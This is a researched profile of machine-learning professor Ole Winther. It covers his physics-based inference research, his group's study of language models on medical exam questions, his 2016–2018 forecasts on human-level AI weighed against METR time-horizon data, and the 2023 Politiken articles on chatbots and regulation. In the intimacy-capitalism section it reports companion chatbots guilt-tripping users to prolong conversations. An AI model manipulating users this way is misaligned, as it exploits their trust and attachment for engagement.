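# Ole Winther on large language models and AI risk

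## Who Ole Winther is and what he works on

Ole Winther, born in Denmark on 18 December 1967, is a professor of machine learning who holds chairs at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and the University of Copenhagen. He researches protein sequences, rare diseases, language models and the mathematics of probabilistic models, and has co-founded two companies that make search engines. Since 2016 he has commented publicly on human-level AI, the regulation of language models and Denmark's capacity to build its own.

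### Career, posts and companies

Winther earned a master's degree in physics from the University of Copenhagen in 1994 and a PhD in physics there in 1998. He also has a bachelor's degree in computer science, according to his DTU staff profile, *Ole Winther*. His CV, published by the University of Copenhagen, lists a postdoctoral fellowship in complex systems at Lund University in Sweden from 1998 to 2000. He then held short research posts at DTU in informatics and biological sequence analysis before becoming associate professor there in 2001. From 2006 he also led a bioinformatics group in Copenhagen. He became a full professor at DTU in 2016 and took a second professorship in 2018, at the University of Copenhagen and Rigshospitalet, the city's main teaching hospital. He started DTU's bachelor's programme in AI and data, and had published more than 150 peer-reviewed papers by May 2023.

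Winther and the computer scientist Christian Igel lead the group on learning theory and optimisation at the Pioneer Centre for AI. The centre opened in Copenhagen at the end of 2021 with DKK 352.4 million from foundations, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Pioneer Centre for AI*. The centre's *Learning theory and optimisation* lists the group's aims, which include explanations that people can interpret, well-calibrated detection of unfamiliar patterns, and mathematical models of fairness.

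He also heads the Danish unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of more than 2,000 AI researchers and students. Researchers from three Copenhagen institutions founded the unit in 2019 as ELLIS Unit Copenhagen, and Winther became its head in 2021. The unit added the universities of Aalborg, Aarhus and Southern Denmark and changed its name on 1 March 2026, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *ELLIS Unit Denmark*, but his web page still uses the old name. ELLIS lists two directors for Denmark, Winther and Søren Hauberg of DTU.

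His larger business interest is Raffle (raffle.ai), which sells AI search and chat to companies and public bodies. Winther founded it with Suzanne Lauritzen in 2018, when, according to Raffle's *About us* page, the price of computing had fallen far enough to use large models on a single company's documents. The American investor K1 led a funding round of DKK 120 million in January 2022. *Search engine-startup Raffle.ai raises DKK 120m in funding round* (2022), a summary of a report in the Danish business daily Børsen, lists 27% beside each founder's name, apparently their individual shareholdings at the time. It is less clear whether he still has an executive role. Winther calls himself chief research officer on his own page, and one page on Raffle's site gives him the same title, but the company's other page lists him only as co-founder. In January 2025 he told DTU's computing department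 that he was involved in a Danish startup for search and chat. That commercial interest is relevant to his favourable view of freely downloadable models. His other company is FindZebra, a search engine for rare diseases, where he gives his title as chief technology officer.

### From magnets to generative models

Winther's earliest research was in statistical physics, and the problem he worked on there recurs in almost all his later work. Physicists describe a magnet as a collection of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), where spins i and j interact with strength J_ij. Calculating the exact average direction m_i of spin i requires a sum over every possible arrangement of the spins. A hundred spins have 2^100 arrangements, about 10^30, which is too many to sum directly.

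The naive mean-field approximation replaces a spin's neighbours by their averages. That leaves one equation per spin, where h_i is the outside field acting on it:

m_i = tanh(h_i + Σ_j J_ij m_j)

A computer can solve these equations by repeated substitution, but they don't correct for feedback, in which spin i changes the average of spin j, which then affects i. The TAP equations, named after the physicists Thouless, Anderson and Palmer, subtract this effect. *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (2009) tested them on data from simulated networks of nerve cells. The simpler approximation does badly for large or very active populations, but the TAP version recovered the couplings well for 100 cells.

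The amount to subtract depends on the statistical pattern of the couplings, which the original TAP equations assume in advance. Winther and Manfred Opper, a physicist now in Berlin and a co-author since at least 1996, removed this assumption. Their adaptive TAP method writes the echo for each spin as V_i m_i and solves for V_i along with the other unknowns. The method can therefore handle any statistical structure in the couplings, as *Ising distribution as a latent variable model* (2018) explains.

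Bayesian statistics runs into the same sum. A latent-variable model explains data x by quantities z that nobody observes: a patient's symptoms by a disease, say. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation as p(z|x) = p(x,z) / p(x), and the denominator p(x) is a sum over every possible z. Approximate inference replaces the exact p(z|x) with a simpler distribution q(z|x), chosen from a family that a computer can handle. Any choice of q gives a lower bound on the quantity that was out of reach:

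log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)]

Here E_q means the average over values of z drawn from q. One hidden yes-or-no quantity is enough to see the bound at work. Let z be 1 or 0 with equal probability, and let the observed x have probability 0.8 if z = 1 and 0.2 if z = 0. Then p(x,z=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and p(x,z=0) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so p(x) = 0.5 and log p(x) = −0.693 (natural logarithm). Suppose q ignores the data and gives z = 1 a probability of 0.5. The bound is then

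0.5 × (log 0.4 − log 0.5) + 0.5 × (log 0.1 − log 0.5) = −0.916

which falls short of the true value by 0.223. The exact posterior probability of z = 1 is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and with q set to 0.8 the bound rises to −0.693 and the shortfall vanishes. Overconfidence has a cost too: at q = 0.99 the bound drops back to −0.874. The shortfall is always the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the true posterior, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. Raising the bound therefore pulls q towards the right answer, a point that *Autoencoders* (2020) sets out in general form.

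Naive mean-field uses this recipe with a q that treats every hidden quantity as independent of the others. Adaptive TAP can be more accurate but doesn't guarantee a lower bound. Winther has worked on both kinds of method. In 2013 he, Opper and Ulrich Paquet published a way to calculate corrections to a third method, expectation propagation.

The variational autoencoder uses the bound to train neural networks. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) trained one network, the recognition network, to turn an observation x into a distribution q(z|x), and a second to turn z back into data. The same recognition network handles every observation, whereas earlier methods often had to fit a new q for each one. Kingma and Welling also rewrote the random draw of z so that ordinary gradient methods could adjust both networks to raise the bound. After training, the second network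 can turn a newly drawn z into a new image or gene-expression profile.

Variational autoencoders with many layers of hidden variables were hard to train. Winther was last author of *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues, 2016), which used evidence from the data to correct the model's top-down predictions at each layer. This gave a tighter bound and made use of the deeper layers. In 2019, he and three co-authors presented BIVA, which added shortcuts between layers and an inference network that runs in both directions, to close the gap to autoregressive models.

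### How language models learn

Autoregressive models, which include language models, generate data one piece at a time, each conditional on those before it. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it can then write, answer questions and summarise. It assigns a text the probability p(w₁) × p(w₂|w₁) × p(w₃|w₁,w₂) and so on. Because there are no hidden variables to sum over, training can use this exact probability instead of a bound on it.

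Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and developers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the actual next piece of text more probable. Fine-tuning then trains the model further for a task or a way of answering. One fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Winther gave a similar account of the two stages in DTU Compute's *Chinese language model excites DTU's AI researchers* (2025), though he simplified the first as training on all the data on the internet.

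### Proteins and rare diseases

Much of Winther's applied work treats proteins as a kind of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters, and the cell sends different proteins to different places, such as the nucleus, the outer membrane or the space outside. DeepLoc, which he published with José Juan Almagro Armenteros and others in 2017, uses the string to predict where the protein ends up. A related tool, SignalP, looks for signal peptides, short stretches of the chain that direct where the cell sends the protein. A biologist with thousands of newly sequenced proteins can use such predictions to choose which ones to test in the lab.

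FindZebra is a search engine for rare diseases. A doctor types in symptoms and receives a list of candidate diseases and genes. The name comes from the advice to medical students that hoofbeats mean horses, not zebras, which misleads them when the patient has a rare disease. The engine runs on open-source search software and searches a small set of sources, including the rare-disease database Orphanet and the genetics catalogue OMIM, so that pages about common illnesses do not crowd out pages about rare ones.

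In *FindZebra*, Dragusin, Petcu and colleagues (2013) tested the search engine on 56 real diagnostic cases and found that it outperformed Google. In *Rare disease diagnosis*, Svenstrup, Jørgensen and Winther (2015) compared it with Google, OMIM's own search and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, also on 56 cases. Winther is an author of both papers, so the makers were testing their own tool, and on a small sample. The group has since extended the engine to published case reports. FindZebra intends it mainly for physicians and urges anyone with a personal complaint to see one.

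### The medical-questions study

In 2022 Winther's group moved from retrieving medical text to asking language models to answer medical questions. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Patterns*, covers three rounds of work. The first, in July 2022, used InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The second, in December 2022, used Codex, a related model trained on computer code. In September 2023 the group added open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon. The OpenAI models had 175 billion parameters, and the open-weight models had between 7 and 70 billion.

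The group chose three sets of questions. MedQA-USMLE has case descriptions averaging 117 words, in the style of the American medical licensing examination, with four possible answers. MedMCQA has short questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, also with four options. PubMedQA has questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, each with the abstract of a research paper.

The group did not retrain the models for the task. It varied only the prompt, the text a user gives the model. With a direct prompt, the group asked for the answer immediately. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it added a cue such as "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked for the answer. The group also tried 29 alternative cues, such as thinking "like a medical expert", but the ones it selected for full testing did not perform significantly better than the original. Other prompts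 included passages from Wikipedia or, with Codex, five worked examples.

With Codex, the group also sampled 100 separate reasoning texts per question and took a vote among their answers. The share of texts that reach a given answer is an estimate of that answer's probability. This approximates the earlier sum over an unobserved quantity z, with the reasoning text as z and random samples replacing the full sum.

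| Model and method | MedQA-USMLE | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned BERT (older, smaller models) | 44.6 | 43.0 | 72.2 |
| InstructGPT, direct answer | 46.0 | 44.0 | 73.2 |
| InstructGPT, step by step (mean of five cues) | 46.1 | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| Codex, five examples, vote over 100 texts | 60.2 | 59.7 (62.7 on test set) | 78.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, five examples, vote over 50 texts | 62.5 | 53.6 | – |
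| Pass mark for human candidates | 60.0 | 50.0 | – |
| Level of human experts | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers. Unless marked otherwise, the MedMCQA results are for the validation questions. This is clearer in the preprint by Liévin and colleagues than in the journal version.

When InstructGPT answered each question once, step-by-step prompting left its licensing score about the same and lowered its PubMedQA score by 13 points. Adding Wikipedia passages helped slightly, and a vote across twelve prompts brought the licensing score to 53.1%. The large gain came from combining Codex with worked examples and many samples. Even so, Codex cleared the licensing pass mark by only 0.2 points, or about three questions in 1,300, which is well within the margin of chance. Llama 2 scored two points higher with less than half the parameters, which was a firmer pass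 and a more surprising one in 2023. The share of samples that agreed on an answer was also a fairly good estimate of the probability that it was right. When 80% agreed, the answer was right about 80% of the time, though the match was looser on PubMedQA.

Christoffer Egeberg Hother, a physician at Rigshospitalet, read 50 of InstructGPT's reasoning texts on licensing questions and marked what was right and wrong in each. Of the 34 that led to a wrong answer, 29 contained a faulty reasoning step, 25 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge and 17 contained a misreading of the question or its context. Nearly half of the 34 never narrowed the choice to one option. But 20 of the 34 also contained at least one sound reasoning step, and 22 showed correct recall of some relevant knowledge. The 16 texts that led to correct answers had fewer errors, with two faulty steps and four gaps in knowledge.

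The group concluded from this evidence that the models could often reason about medicine. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the models often wrote sound medical reasoning. A single annotator judged 50 texts, and a readable argument does not prove that the model reached its answer by that route. Another reason for caution is that InstructGPT favoured certain answer letters, especially D, even after the researchers shuffled the options, which suggests that it sometimes fell back on a default when it had no answer. Liévin and colleagues also acknowledged the concern that the training data may have included benchmark questions, in which case part of a score would reflect memorisation.

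The scores were already out of date when the paper appeared. By then, GPT-4 had reached 86.1% on the licensing questions and Google's Med-PaLM 2 had reached 86.5%, both within a point of the expert score. Winther's group had to use prompts to get models to write out their steps before answering, but developers now train reasoning models to do this, largely through reinforcement learning. *OpenMedEval*, a test of 172 open models on 93 medical datasets, found that reasoning models scored 20 to 40 points higher than general-purpose models. One reasoning model with 14 billion parameters averaged 73.1% and beat a general-purpose model almost thirty times its size.

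In 2026, passing licensing questions is weak evidence of how good a model is, and the debate is now about what such scores are worth in a clinic. Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, the set Winther's group had used, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that 68 questions remained after a clinician checked them. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, reports that the models scored lower on the altered versions. This is evidence against treating an exam score as a measure of clinical reasoning, but it concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest systems have changed a good deal since. Whether models have memorized test questions is still under discussion, and *From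 Small to Large* (2026), a paper from November, covers benchmark contamination alongside medical reasoning and model size.

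## His 2016 lecture and 2018 interview on human-level AI

Winther discussed human-level AI, meaning AI that matches human intelligence in all areas, in a lecture in November 2016 and an interview in March 2018. In the lecture, he expected rapid progress. In the interview, he said human-level AI was very distant, denied that growth was exponential, and named autonomous weapons as the danger that needed attention. His warning about weapons has held up much better than his other two judgements.

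### The lecture

Winther opens the slides for the lecture, *Statistical artificial intelligence* (2016), by asking whether we are heading towards the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people lose control of the result. Below the question he quotes Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In an email to a friend, Musk expected "something seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most, and described AI's growth as "close to exponential". Winther repeats the question on the last slide, but the slides do not include his answer.

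Much of the lecture was about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Under the heading "We need bigger brains", Winther compared two networks from ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into categories. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for its nearest competitor. It had 8 layers and needed 1.4 gigaflops, or 1.4 billion arithmetic operations, per image. ResNet, which the slide dates to 2016, had 152 layers, needed 22.6 gigaflops per image and had an error rate of 3.5%.

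ResNet used sixteen times as much computation as the earlier network and made less than a quarter as many errors. Winther attributed these figures to the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such networks run on. The figures do not isolate the effect of computing power, because ResNet also had a new design, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer. Networks that deep had been very hard to train without such shortcuts.

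He also explained AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that had beaten a leading Go professional earlier that year. A game with b possible moves per turn and d turns has about b^d possible courses. By the figures on his slides that makes 35^80, or about 10^123, for chess and 250^150, or about 10^360, for Go. AlphaGo could not search them all, so it first learned to imitate moves from expert games and then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training adjusted the network's parameters ρ for every move it had made:

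Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training raises the probability of every move in a won game and lowers it for every move in a lost one. This signal is crude because a good move in a lost game counts as a bad one, so the network needs many games to average out such errors.

On his summary slide, Winther told the audience to "expect fast progress in coming years!" and then listed limits. He predicted that deep learning would dominate vision, speech and text, where data are plentiful, but not problems with few examples and many measurements of each. He noted that deep learning needs a lot of data, whereas natural learning often takes a single example. He also wrote that reinforcement learning, the method in the equation above, "is difficult!"

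Fast progress did follow, and the limits have changed but not disappeared. Pre-training still takes enormous amounts of text, but a pre-trained model can learn a new task from a few worked examples, as Codex did in the medical-questions study. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is still hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

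### Old models on faster computers

Sixteen months after the lecture, DTU interviewed Winther for *Should we fear AI?* (2018). Asked about common misconceptions, he began with the belief that "strong artificial intelligence" was close. "We're very far from that scenario," he said, adding that it might come one day, "in a thousand years". He gave no calculation for the figure, and it reads more as a way of saying "not for a very long time" than as a forecast.

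The other misconception was that technology was growing exponentially and "more or less out of control", a view he attributed to Musk among others. Winther said the recent burst of progress came about because computers had become powerful enough to run models developed more than 25 years earlier. Researchers had abandoned those models as failures, but "with a few adjustments" they worked well. He said researchers could reuse existing learning algorithms and didn't need to develop new ones.

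This is a good account of how neural networks learn. By the 1980s, researchers had worked out the standard way to train them, which traces each error back through the layers. AlphaGo learned from wins and losses using a rule from 1992, and developers now train language models with closely related rules.

It is a poorer account of what the networks look like. Winther's 2016 slides list recurrent networks as the tool for sequences such as text. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, so information from early in a long text tends to fade. In 2017, the year before the interview, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. It lets each word draw directly on the words before it. The network calculates a query q for the current word, and a key k_j and a value v_j for each word j that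 the current word can draw on. All of these are lists of n numbers. The weight on word j is

w_j = exp(q·k_j / √n) / Σ_l exp(q·k_l / √n)

and the current word receives the weighted sum Σ_j w_j v_j. A word whose key matches the query well therefore counts for more, however far back it stands. During training the network can do this for every position in a text at once, which suits graphics chips and makes very large models practical. That is more than a small adjustment to a model from the early 1990s. Winther's own group was designing new models too, with the ladder autoencoder in 2016 and BIVA in 2019.

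Even if computing power had caused nearly all the progress, that would not imply that future progress would be slow. By the figures in Winther's slides, the computation per image was growing exponentially, doubling about once a year for a sixteenfold rise between 2012 and 2016. His conclusion needs another premise, perhaps that the old models offered a one-time gain that researchers would soon exhaust, or that hardware would stop improving. He stated neither in the interview.

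A better argument for his position, which he did not make, is that exponential growth in computing may lead to much slower growth in what AI can do. Sixteen times the computation cut the error rate by a factor of less than five. Determining whether ability does grow more slowly would require a way to measure it.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself takes. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, put the horizon of the best models in March 2025 at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

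Growth of this kind follows h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d), where h₀ is the starting horizon and d the doubling time. Starting from 50 minutes in March 2025 and doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about six hours twenty months later, in November 2026. In METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but growth has sped up.

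People who expected fast progress have also struggled to forecast it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure was close to her original guess.

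Several analysts have looked for faults in the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. This does not discount the growth since March 2025, which began above that range.

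*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

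A bigger problem is how far the horizons carry over to ordinary work. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole rather than run an automatic check. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

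In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and he finds that the gap is widening. If he is right, the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in a real research job.

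This helps Winther less than it seems to, because a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI in real work would be a year and a half behind the chart, or nearly three years behind at the older pace of seven months. The lag would be longer if AI improves more slowly at real work, as Naam argues, but the OpenAI data he used also show rapid improvement. In October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

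METR's figures are strong evidence against Winther's view as a forecast, but they do not show that he misread the progress he had seen, because he was describing the technology of 2018 and METR's trend starts in 2019. On software tasks, growth has been close to exponential for seven years. AI still falls short of people in judgement and open-ended work, so human-level AI in the full sense has not arrived. But "very far" is now hard to defend, and nothing in the data supports a thousand years.

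His shorter-term forecast was also wrong. He said in 2018 that the coming years would mainly bring narrow AI for profit, such as voice and face recognition on phones, because private companies did most of the development. He was right about the companies' role, but by 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, the general-purpose model his group used in its first round of medical tests.

### Hysteria

Winther also told DTU that there was "an element of hysteria" in the debate and that people should not fear AI, which was "just another technology" that most of them already had in their phones. The ten-year outer limit in Musk's email passed in 2024 without the kind of disaster Musk seemed to have in mind, which gives Winther's view some support.

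However, a missed deadline is weak evidence about the risk from later systems, and Winther's reassurance relied on his beliefs that human-level AI was remote and growth was under control. The first belief has weakened. On the second, a heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. That falls short of the runaway self-improvement in the singularity story, but it is the same type of feedback loop. Anyone who calls the fears hysterical in 2026 needs a different argument, for example that developers can control very capable systems.

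Any statements Winther has made after 2018 on human-level AI, extinction risk or a pause in development are hard to find. His name does not appear in the press list of P1, the Pioneer Centre for AI, in any entry up to August 2025.

### Autonomous weapons

The danger he did take seriously in 2018 was AI in weapons. He said that within a few years, hardware would be fast and light enough for cheap autonomous drones carrying weapons and face-recognition software. He wanted to prohibit such drones through international conventions like those on chemical weapons.

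The technical forecast was broadly right. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in some conflict zones, though not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The report does not mention face recognition, so the particular weapon he described may be yet to come.

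The convention does not exist. When Winther spoke, states were already discussing the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference, where Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported the idea or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a single state can block them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

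Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night. He is not a neutral witness, since he writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By his account, supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding text, for the vaguer "instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

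A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. It is a small step compared with what Winther asked for, since the chemical weapons convention is a binding ban and the Geneva mandate guarantees neither a ban nor a binding text.

### Chess and paid work

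DTU also asked whether people would make themselves superfluous. Winther answered that this underestimated "human creativity in finding something to do". After a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, people kept playing, studied how the machine had done it and learned something new.

That is true of chess, and it probably holds for other things people do for their own sake. A machine that was better than any human at music or mathematics would not make either one pointless for the people who enjoy it. Experts can also learn from a program that finds moves no person had considered.

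Paid work is different because the customer usually wants the result. Chess fans pay to watch people compete, so a stronger computer does not replace the contest. But a company that needs a contract translated has a reason to switch to a program that does the job as well for less. The translator may well find something else to do, as Winther expected, but the chess example gives no reason to think it will pay as much, or at all. A stronger case for his optimism would have to come from economics, since cheaper work can increase demand and new kinds of jobs can appear. He did not make that case in the interview, and in 2023 he co-signed articles that warned about jobs as well as security.

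For now, many jobs are safe simply because AI does not do them well enough. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, and the fact that people still play chess is little comfort to a contractor in that position.

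## The 2023 Politiken articles on language models, companies and regulation

In May and June 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a group of Danish professors published four feature articles on language models in the newspaper Politiken. Winther signed the last three. The group warned that companies would use chatbots to win people's trust and profit from it, and proposed a publicly funded language model to compete with the commercial ones. Denmark has since funded a much smaller project, and the EU has postponed the strictest part of its AI law until at least December 2027.

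### Four articles and a talk

The series opened on 10 May with *Can you date more than one chatbot at a time?* (Adler-Nissen, Søgaard and colleagues, 2023), a general introduction to language models and their risks, from faked voices on the telephone to attacks on critical infrastructure. Winther did not co-write it. The four signatories were Rebecca Adler-Nissen and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, Sune Lehmann of DTU and Michael Bang Petersen of Aarhus University.

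Winther joined them for the article on intimacy capitalism, published on 23 May (22 May according to P1). The University of Copenhagen lists the same five authors for *The battle for control of artificial intelligence is crucial*, published on 9 June. It probably dealt with authoritarian governments and organised crime, since the group referred back to both subjects in the last article, on 15 June.

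Winther did not sign the 10 May article, so its claims cannot be attributed to him. It described language models as developing at an exponential rate, though in 2018 he had called the belief that technology develops exponentially a misconception. It also warned that entire job categories were under threat. The three articles he did sign are joint work, which also limits what can be attributed to him.

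A talk he gave alone that spring is a better guide to his own views. On 12 April he was the first speaker at a conference on AI and knowledge held by lex.dk, Denmark's national encyclopedia. The encyclopedia's Danish white paper, *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023), summarises his explanation of how ChatGPT works. He warned that a model fresh from pre-training may answer anything, including how to build a bomb, until people correct it. Its answers are only probable text, and it cannot determine whether they are true.

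The first of his three recommendations was about regulation. According to the editors' summary, he said that stronger AI can and will be used for manipulation, and that only rules for the internet and social media can ensure that the technology does good. He had been more relaxed in 2018, when he told people not to fear AI. But as with his earlier warning about armed drones, the danger he named was what people would do with AI, not what AI might do by itself.

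### Intimacy capitalism

*Fasten your seatbelt* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023), the article of 23 May, developed the point about manipulation. It began with Replika, a companion chatbot that always takes the user's side. When the company updated the software, some users felt they had lost a loved one, which they called "post update blues". According to the article, Replika had two million users in 2018 and more than ten million in 2021. Snapchat, the main social network for Danish children, had just given its users a chatbot too.

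The group explained the attachment using superstimuli, which the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen described in the 1950s as exaggerated signals that provoke a stronger response than the real thing. A songbird, for example, will leave its own eggs to sit on a larger and more colourful fake. The group argued that a chatbot can have a similar effect on people, who readily see faces in electrical sockets and intentions in moving triangles. They cited research in which the more human a chatbot seemed, the more people enjoyed it and the less they wanted to switch to a human. Another study found the most enjoyment among people with social anxiety, whom such a chatbot might help or exploit.

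Social media companies hold people's attention and sell it to advertisers, but the adverts often work badly. The group asked readers to imagine a poster for headphones at a bus stop, and then a former colleague who sits down and says her new headphones are the best she has ever tried. Most people would trust the colleague. A company that owns a trusted chatbot could therefore influence its users more than any poster. It would also know their daily thoughts, and could offer a product when they would find it hardest to refuse. The group called this intimacy capitalism.

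Their evidence that people become attached to chatbots was stronger than their evidence that a company can use this attachment to steer them. The colleague in the café has nothing to gain, but a chatbot that recommends headphones for a fee is closer to a salesman. Users who find out may stop trusting it. The group also cited a study led by David Rand of MIT, in which matching political messages to traits such as age and education raised their impact by 70%. That increase is relative, so if an ordinary message persuades 2 people in 100, a matched one would persuade 3.4. The study did not test the effect of intimacy.

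Research from 2025 supports the worry about attachment more than the worry about tailored persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and his co-authors tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness much more than tailoring arguments to the individual, which added little. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors found that when users said goodbye to companion apps, the chatbot tried to prolong the conversation in roughly two cases in five, using tactics such as making the user feel guilty or dropping a teasing hint. In experiments, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times, though curiosity and anger drove the effect more than enjoyment did.

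The harm to users is harder to establish. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the heaviest users reported more loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. The participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

The group did not propose remedies until the June article. These included a ban on engagement optimisation (designing a product to maximise the time people spend on it) and on features such as infinite scroll and streaks, the counters that reward daily use. The group also mentioned labels, like those on food, showing whether a model works better for some groups of people than for others.

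A ban on engagement optimisation would need a careful definition, because any good product brings people back. In one workable version, a regulator could forbid developers from rewarding long conversations during reinforcement learning, since this trains a chatbot to prolong them, and could inspect the training records. The EU AI Act has no such rule. It prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye would probably not meet that standard.

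### The clerk and the "Cern" for language models

In *Create a public alternative to the tech giants*, Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) began their argument for a public model with a municipal clerk who is short of time and wants help from a language model. The best models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, but she could hardly use them without breaking the law. Her municipality must keep personal data secure, and neither company guaranteed that. She must not discriminate between citizens, yet language models work better for some people than for others. It was also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. Her alternative was far weaker technology, and the group expected thousands of teachers, doctors, lawyers and home carers to face the same dilemma.

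Open-source models offered one alternative, and developers were already turning Meta's Llama into chatbots for a few thousand dollars. But the group doubted that such projects would catch up with GPT-4 on their own. Microsoft and Google could reach people through office software and a search engine they already used. OpenAI had so many users that it could improve its chatbots faster than anyone else. Google also had almost unlimited computing power, as did OpenAI through Microsoft.

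Open models have since come close to the best commercial ones, as DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025. The group was right that small projects would not achieve this alone, because DeepSeek is a company with its own money and computers. But DeepSeek had far fewer users than OpenAI, so the advantage of user data was smaller than the group believed.

They thought regulation was necessary but not enough. A law can require a company to make its product safer, but the clerk would still depend on a company in San Francisco or Seattle for a tool that might become as basic as the power grid. They wanted rules on market monopolies, stable supply and access to the models' inner workings. The same rules could serve as the specification for a public model.

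The group called this model "a Cern of language modelling", after the European physics laboratory that member states pay for jointly. The public sector already has contact with every citizen and has systems for age checks and data security, so a European model could quickly gain as many users as OpenAI had. As a source of staff, the group pointed to the growing number of people from OpenAI and Google applying to universities. They thought training would cost the least, and maintenance and daily operation the most.

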